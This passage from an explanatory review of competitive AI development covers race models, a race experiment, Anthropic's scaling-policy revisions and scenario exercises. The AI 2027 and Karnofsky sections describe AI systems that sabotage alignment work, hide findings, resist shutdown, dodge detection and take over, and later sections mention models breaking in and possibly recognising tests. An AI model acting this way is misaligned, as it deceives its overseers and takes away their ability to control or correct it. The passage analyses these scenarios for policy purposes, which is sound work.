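| Separate choices, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The racing row consists of scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the 50% research share and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on those inputs and requires companies to cut capability research almost to nothing, which is much more drastic than the pauses of 2026. A 12-month limit on the delay is closer to what companies might accept, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

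The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes two causes: the reward for arriving early, and each company's failure to count all the hazard it adds. If he removes the reward first, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each company count all its hazard, removing the reward closes only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of its danger will take three times as much of it for any given reward. The average of the two results is 65%. In a milder scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%.

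The chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of companies. With two, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance is 53%. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95%, and the chance is 81%. Gan's results agree with the earlier model about adding competitors, but he assumes that each extra company brings its own computing power without changing the industry's hazard at a given research share.

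### One company's restraint

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three companies slows down and the other two adjust. The last column shows his contest formula applied to those results. If all three companies race, each has a 33% chance of winning the prize.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to use the restrained share | Restrained company's chance of the prize |
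|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

The most cautious company cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. This is a large benefit, but only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, and the company almost certainly loses the prize. Most of the improvement comes from removing the danger of its own system. The chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed down at all.

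This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a leader's example will slow its competitors, but more encouraging for a company deciding whether its own restraint is worthwhile, provided it cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. With a smaller sacrifice, at a 10% research share, the company still has a 19% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is seven percentage points lower than under full racing.

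Gan finds that open publication could end the race without a common rule. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its research. The companies would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. A cautious leader would also have to give up its lead, which it may need for defence or negotiations.

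Gan's model keeps safety spending fixed, holds each company's research share constant over time, and leaves customer revenue out of its payoff. A real company could race early and slow down later, or respond when a competitor's research falters. Some of the numbers also hold only under certain assumptions. For example, if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the assumed 50% research share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest.

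### An experiment with human players

People may not behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed data from 338 people who played a two-company race online. In each round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4.

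The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then have a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

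At the higher risks, two players would do much worse if both chose unsafe development than if both chose safe development. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, each would expect to earn 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels and 64% of the time at 10%, a small to moderate difference. The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the earlier results.

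The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. In another, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

Players who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often in some situations, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, each step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan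 this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Strangers playing for a few pounds may behave differently from a company's directors. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and players who lost were never at risk. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to competition when their recklessness endangers only themselves, not when it endangers everyone.

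### When the size of the disaster does not matter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the opposite assumption, that a disaster hurts both players equally whoever causes it. Suppose a system is safe with probability π, the prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
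- for the other player, −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Each player would rather deploy first whenever the prize V is above I/π. If π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100, that threshold is 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 37.5. The range between these values is the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 262.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a greater danger makes the region larger.

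In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger makes restraint more likely. This differs from the result of the suicide-region model because their firms can reduce the danger by slowing down together. In the suicide-region model, a player that waits only lets its rival deploy an equally risky system. That model reasonably describes two developers that are level and ready to deploy. It fits a developer with a six-month lead less well, because that developer can use the time to make its system safer before the rival is ready.

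The pressure is stronger if a player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose it gives its system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. With D at 100, going first seems to prevent 10 units of expected damage, which covers the entire cost of deployment. The player would deploy even if the prize were worthless, solely because of inaction risk.

Sharing the prize makes deployment less urgent. In the example with D at 100 and equally safe systems, the suicide region disappears if the second player is sure to receive at least 40% of the prize. That is a much larger share than a company would normally offer a competitor, but the result gives some support to agreements in which developers deploy the safest system and divide the income.

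### Where the models agree and what they leave out

In all four models, the reward for beating a rival is a main cause of unsafe development. The models give little support to the idea that a cautious developer can stay in front of equally capable competitors willing to take more risk. In the one-move race, a developer has room to be cautious only if it starts with a lead. Fudenberg and Koh's leader lets its rival catch up, and Gan's most restrained company almost always loses the prize. A cautious developer has better prospects if a rule binds everyone or competitors share the gains, but then staying in front matters less.

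These conclusions depend heavily on the models' assumptions about developers. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their own profits, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about wider losses. Karnofsky's plan requires a cautious developer that does care about those losses. The models could therefore exaggerate how quickly it would start racing, while being fairly accurate about its less careful competitors.

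The firms in the model also agree about the hazard, unlike real developers. Suppose in the pacing example one firm believes the hazard is 10% a year and the other believes it is 2%. The optimistic firm will race, because 2% is below the lower cutoff. The worried firm will then race too, because 10% is not high enough to justify slowing down alone. Convincing evidence of danger could lead both firms to slow down, even if it changed only the optimistic firm's estimate.

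In most of these models, followers advance at a speed that does not depend on what the leader has discovered. A leader that slowed down and released less would give real followers less to copy, so it may lose less of its lead than the models imply.

None of the models includes a leader that uses its system to protect people from other systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such protection would make the safety threshold rise faster. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the higher cutoff would fall from 15% to 9% a year. With a hazard of 10%, racing would then stop being an equilibrium, and both firms would have reason to slow down. But if only the leader's system can provide this protection, the leader has a safety reason to stay in front, and possibly an excuse to race. A model that included protection would need to specify how much of it each month of lead provides, and nobody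 has measured that.

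## What safety-focused developers have done under competition

Anthropic's founders bet that a careful company could do better than these models suggest. It would stay at the frontier, hold back when that mattered, and draw its competitors towards safer practices. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei called this influence on competitors the "Race to the Top", which he defined as showing by example "that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them.

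Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that applicants may praise whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value.

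Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't have to be first, since Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind.

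Anthropic has reached the frontier, with models at or near the top of Epoch AI's index in October and November 2026. It is harder to establish whether the company holds back when restraint matters, and whether other developers follow.

### From a promise to pause to conditions for a delay

Anthropic made its clearest promise to hold back in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, deals mainly with people with limited resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them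 later.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers eight revisions, which include these changes:

- October 2024: Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one left too little time to improve the tests.
- March 2025: It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.
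- May 2025: It stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it put ASL-3 into effect.
- February 2026: It rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.
- July 2026: It specified that AI does not cross the threshold for accelerating AI research if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are persuasive. Few employees could steal a model, for example, and someone who wants help with a weapon is more likely to get past the public version's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. Some revisions also tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

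But Anthropic relaxed at least two requirements when it was close to having to meet them. One was the insider rule, and the other applied to models able to do the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 did not prompt it, but the change spared Anthropic a difficult decision about its next models.

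The current structure separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations include:

- Security that can withstand routine operations by the best state hackers, once a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons.
- A strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.
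- A strong argument, at the same threshold, that the models have no dangerous goals of their own, with allowance for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic promises less on its own. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, pay for ambitious security research, log all its important AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. The rewrite also added the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways past its biological-weapons filters.

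Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

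### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy required something no company could achieve alone. Protecting model weights against determined states might have meant stopping AI development for years. He expected some competitors to treat such a pause as an opportunity, and outsiders to dismiss it as a false alarm because the tests gave ambiguous results. In his view, safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, like the filters Anthropic built to meet ASL-3. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well in advance.

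In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke a promise, though he thinks it was right to admit that it would not keep it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

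According to thezvi, Anthropic gained support from these assurances, and its reversal makes future promises between companies, or between companies and governments, harder to trust. Hubinger replies that he was describing the policy's limits and never claimed that they could not change. That is a fair reading of his words, but limits give outsiders little protection if the company can change them whenever it reaches them.

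The old text left Anthropic more room than the assurances suggested. GovAI found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also let it do so if any developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

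GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a strong incentive to describe its own contribution to the danger as small. They preferred an open change of policy. But they expected that admitting to unacceptable danger in a risk report would cause much less alarm than a pause, and they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also wanted Anthropic to set some firm minimums, such as a fixed level of staff or spending for its roadmap.

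Anthropic kept the safeguards it could put in place at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped the commitment that might have stopped its work. Outsiders should therefore treat a voluntary promise to pause as a forecast of what the company will want to do, and trust it less the more the company would lose by pausing.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) also let the companies' safeguards depend on what competitors do.

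| Framework | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All competitors with highly capable models are careful, or no competitor is close | Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |
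| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, if it says so publicly, stays more protective than that competitor and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not follow its own in full |

Each clause is reasonable for one company, since expensive safeguards achieve less if an attacker can use another company's model. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer near the frontier can free all the others to lower their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that developer helps only a little, because OpenAI could keep it with safeguards that are only slightly better.

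The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass as more companies relax their standards. Suppose a careless company's model gives an attacker a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while four careful companies' models give him none. If all four lower their standards to match the careless company's and the attacker tries each model independently, his chance rises to 41%. The last company to relax adds less than 7 percentage points, so it can call its own contribution small even though the total risk has roughly quadrupled.

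Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, by contrast, encourages caution, but it depends on competitors being careful first. If every company waits for strong evidence that the others are careful, they may all remain careless. Even careful companies may be unable to prove that they are. If each of four careful competitors has an independent 70% chance of producing convincing evidence, the chance that all four do is 24%. Outside evaluators could raise that figure, and a few unconditional minimums of the kind GovAI proposed would give other companies a standard to match.

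The promise about leads would rarely apply in a close race. If two companies with the same promise are level, neither has to delay. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. If it led by three months and considered a lead of under one month insignificant, it would delay for two months at most.

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether its models are "highly capable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic's definition also involves a doubling, but METR's estimate doesn't settle the question because Anthropic measures overall capability and compares against the fastest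 sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

### What competitors copied and what restraint cost

The best evidence for the race to the top is that competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework, and Anthropic reports that some have added filters similar to its own against biological weapons. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, although on narrower terms. But companies also had other reasons to adopt frameworks. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Adopting a framework also commits a company to little if it can revise the framework later.

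Holding back is better evidence of a company's restraint when the company gives up revenue or part of its lead by doing so. By its own account, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI executives had worried about competitors releasing chatbots first. Anthropic gave up a chance to define the market, and its restraint did not prevent the rush that followed.

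A more recent example is Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, reports Amodei's claim that the company held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't verify the length of the delay because they can see when Anthropic released the model but not when it was ready.

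| Anthropic's action | Likely cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Low while the company can revise it | The text |
| Adding ASL-3 filters | Moderate, including some blocked customers | How well the filters work |
| Refusing the Defense Department's terms | An agreement worth up to $200 million, with billions in revenue at risk | Court records |
| Holding back Mythos for four months | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | The release date |
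| Delaying the next model's training by six weeks | Almost half of a three-month lead, if competitors kept going | Very little |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Small | Nothing, unless evaluators report on it |

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Defense Department's terms is the best-documented sacrifice, but it concerned how a customer could use the company's models and did not slow their development. The training delay is more relevant to speed, though the blog Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus for its share sale mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

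The delay affected products less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since paused the general release of newer frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but the rise is a poor guide to the cost because funds that follow a major index had to buy the shares that day anyway.

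The six-week delay was also small compared with the speedup that METR measured. A company that works at twice its former speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still makes 77% more progress than it did in the previous year. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so it probably lost less than six weeks of work. OpenAI also made sacrifices when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so after escapes or failed tests, when continuing would have carried obvious legal and commercial risks.

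Evidence also suggests that companies have cut back on safety under pressure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could justify some of the reduction, but automated tests can't replace the time a person needs to find an unexpected danger.

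Some safety staff have left in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike then joined Anthropic. His move fits Amodei's account of how careful companies attract talent, but it left OpenAI with one fewer senior advocate for caution.

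Release dates are weaker evidence because companies can move an announcement by a day to compete for attention without shortening any tests. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic released major models on the same day in February 2026. The timing matters for safety only if a competitor's date determines when testing has to end.

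### The "better us than them" argument

Safety-focused companies usually justify continuing to compete by arguing that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it should be someone careful. Anthropic warns in its policy that if a responsible company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

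A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let p be the chance that the careful company's system causes a catastrophe, and q the chance for its competitor's. Let w be the chance that the careful company gets there first if it competes, and d the extra risk that its presence adds by making everyone hurry. If the careful company drops out, the risk is q. If it competes, the risk is wp + (1 − w)q + d. Competing is safer only if

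w(q − p) > d.

If p is 20%, q is 30% and w is one half, the careful company should compete only if its presence adds less than five percentage points of risk. The limit is the same if p is 80% and q is 90%. The argument can therefore justify building a system that will probably cause a catastrophe, as long as the competitor's system is more likely to cause one. Every company can also choose estimates of p and q that favour it, so thezvi fears that companies will point to worse competitors to excuse almost any risk when holding back would be expensive.

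The calculation allows for options between full speed and dropping out. Competing more slowly will usually reduce d, though it may also reduce w. "Better us than them" is at most an argument for taking part. A company that uses it to defend its speed still has to explain why a slower pace would be more dangerous.

The usual argument for keeping up is that a company loses influence if it falls behind. It has no frontier models to study, fewer researchers want to join it, and officials listen to it less. Karnofsky adds that a winning company has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down. This is plausible, but influence reduces risk only if the company eventually uses it for something that hurts its own position. If it always saves its influence for a more important moment, it will act the same way as a company that only wants to win.

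Observers therefore can't learn much from measures that require little sacrifice, which both kinds of company would take, or from pauses after a public accident. They need cases in which a company would lose its leading position by being cautious and nobody else forces the decision. The Mythos and training delays come closest, but Anthropic remained at or near the front throughout. A long pause that required a major sacrifice would change thezvi's mind, and he has promised to say so publicly if one happens. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. Anthropic could make its promise testable by stating what evidence would lead it to stop and letting outsiders judge that evidence.

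An early test may come in January 2027. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If a competitor had just released a clearly better model, and METR's researchers inside Anthropic reported that the security work was unfinished, waiting anyway would be strong evidence that Anthropic holds back when it matters. But if Anthropic began training and cited the competitor, thezvi's reading would look right. The competitors' response would test the other half of Amodei's claim, since a real race to the top should lead some of them to adopt similar delays before any law requires it.

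## Scenario exercises about a cautious leading developer

No developer has yet had to choose between caution and keeping its lead while holding a transformative AI system. Researchers study the choice by writing scenarios, which follow one imagined course of events in detail, and by running games in which people play companies and governments and react to one another's moves.

Either exercise can expose a decision that a plan leaves out. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals look good at first but fail "scenario scrutiny", which means tracing their effects through a scenario. For instance, a developer that promises to pause after a warning sign needs to settle who decides whether the sign is real. But neither exercise can show how likely an outcome is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story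 has only about an 11% chance of coming true, however plausible it feels. CFG, a European think tank, presents its AI scenarios as a way to see how different assumptions create different policy problems, not as predictions.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about a leading developer. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Early in the scenario, the leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of other companies. By the autumn of 2027, its lead over the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months. By then OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research and even its cybersecurity.

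The warning sign is ambiguous. Agent-3, an older model that checks Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of Agent-4's internal states also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

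OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. Executives hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The chief executive suggests a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring with almost no loss of speed. In one ending, development continues and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

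After that vote, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so the copies have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies' answers contradict one another, which lets the researchers work out that Agent-4 was hiding discoveries so that it could align the next system to itself. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

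The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice a plot. This transparency is expensive, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold and Agent-4 managed 70-fold. The lead changes as follows in *AI 2027*:

| Date | What happens at OpenBrain | Lead over DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | It shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1 | Two months at first |
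| November 2027 | It gets most of the computing power of five American rivals | Shrinking |
| December 2027 | It works on an aligned successor | None, but it has five times the computing power |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 speeds up its research 200-fold | Ahead again, since DeepCent's AI manages 150-fold |

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its lead for about two months of safety work and regains it with extra chips. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close rival projects and transfer their chips to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders agree in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. Without their consent, the transfer could easily take longer than the lead lasts. Anthropic's much smaller dispute with the Defense Department was still in court after eight months.

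The ending also depends on Agent-4 accepting shutdown, its isolated copies contradicting one another, and researchers finding a training method that works by January. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend much of what OpenBrain does afterwards. *AI 202X*, a game based on the scenario, quotes their admission that the ending makes "optimistic" technical assumptions about alignment.

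*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later variation, changes two assumptions. Two strong competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The shorter lead is closer to what analysts measured among American companies in 2026. It would leave OpenBrain half as long to investigate and its rivals less reason to give up their own projects.

Most of the group behind *AI 2027* now think its dates look early. In the scenario, a system that can replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, later put his median for a similar milestone, the full automation of coding, at late 2029. In a 2026 update from the project, he moved it earlier. The project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026, gives the team's medians as ranging from 2027 to 2030. A delay of a few years would not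 change the logic of the scenario's branch point, but it would give governments longer to prepare for it.

The group published the plan it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Semafor describes it as a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, one American project absorbs its rivals, and the two countries fail to reach a deal in December 2027.

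### Where the 18 months and the 75% come from

The August post also supplied the figures Gan used to calibrate his models. It proposes that the US government cap the risk each AI company may run. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would study each company's safety case and estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates.

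The post uses imaginary assessors to show how officials might choose the cap. The assessors expect the takeoff period to last 18 months if companies go at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They put that chance at around 40% if safety cases are compulsory and the United States still stays ahead of China. The post offers these numbers "for the sake of example", and its authors, who spent less than a week on the whole set of proposals, say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

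The post uses the 40% to derive a cap of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that limit, they would together have a 42% chance of causing a takeover over 18 months. But the rule is supposed to slow companies down. If development took 30 months, the same cap would allow a 60% chance, and holding the total to 40% would require a cap of about 0.57% a month. A monthly limit therefore needs a deadline, or regular tightening, to keep the total risk down.

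The reduction to 40% also depends on how much time the United States has. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models and methods. The one-year estimate is a judgment, and if China needed only six months, American companies would have to return to full speed much sooner.

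The post also compares the risk cap with a simpler rule that would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. The fixed split gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. A risk cap would slow companies more towards the end, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety work. But under a risk cap, companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish one company. The fixed split leaves less room for abuse because an auditor can check it by counting chips.

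### Role-played games

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game about the race to transformative AI. Teams play governments or companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet or Tencent. They choose actions and negotiate over several rounds. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants each. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 later games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

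Companies in these games usually stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation was hard to achieve unless a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Even after teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they often deceived one another. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying transformative AI.

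In one scenario game, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. This is bad news for a developer that hopes to protect everyone through its own restraint, although the evidence is informal. It comes from an independent interviewer who asked the game's three lead facilitators what they remembered. The facilitators did not tally the outcomes, so their account cannot show how often the leading company slowed down.

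The choice of players also limits the evidence. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* tells players that they have been invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge research centre where the game began, lists government and corporate policy teams and students as the game's audience, and one of the game's aims is to make the risks feel more plausible to them. Such players may be more worried about AI than a typical executive, and so play more cautiously. But they may also take more risks than a real executive would, because no real money or lives are at stake and some may simply want an exciting game.

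The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop games while developing the scenario. In these games, team members had to specify what each side would do, and they explored many branches that they did not publish. But a game that starts from the scenario's premises cannot confirm them.

### Karnofsky's stories and Magma's chances

Karnofsky wrote a story of failure and a story of success in early 2023. In the failure story, AI systems fake data or steal money to earn good ratings, and developers penalise each misdeed they catch. Incidents become rarer, and a manager cites this as proof that the next model will be safe. A worried colleague replies that the systems may have learned to avoid getting caught. She asks for a delay, then for regulation, better security and more safety staff, but the manager refuses each request because a competitor would get ahead. AI systems gradually take over companies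 and then countries.

An obvious objection is that people would notice serious misbehaviour, since a bank that loses money calls the police. Karnofsky replies that even human employees can cut corners or plot unnoticed for a long time, and that developers will be tempted to drop expensive checks that seem to find nothing. The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic noticed their models' break-ins and, unlike the manager in the story, stopped work. But OpenAI could also point to Astra's clean record in simulated hacking tests, a result that would be the same whether the model had become safer or had learned to recognise tests.

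The success story depends partly on luck. Fairly simple training and checks turn out to keep the first human-level systems safe enough to use, and developers use those systems for alignment, security and monitoring work before stronger ones arrive. Magma's plan has the same structure but requires less guessing about whom to trust.

In November 2022, two researchers reviewed Karnofsky's plan for Magma and estimated its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One estimated 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%, and the other 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%. They wrote the review together, so the gap shows how much such estimates depend on who makes them.

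Their main technical disagreement with Karnofsky concerned deterrence. He had suggested that even a small chance of catching deception might make it much less common. They replied that deterrence also requires that supervisors rarely punish honest behaviour by mistake. If supervisors penalise 5% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, a system gains nothing by being honest. They also doubted that debates between AI systems would reliably lead a human judge to the truth.

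### A disaster without a single cause

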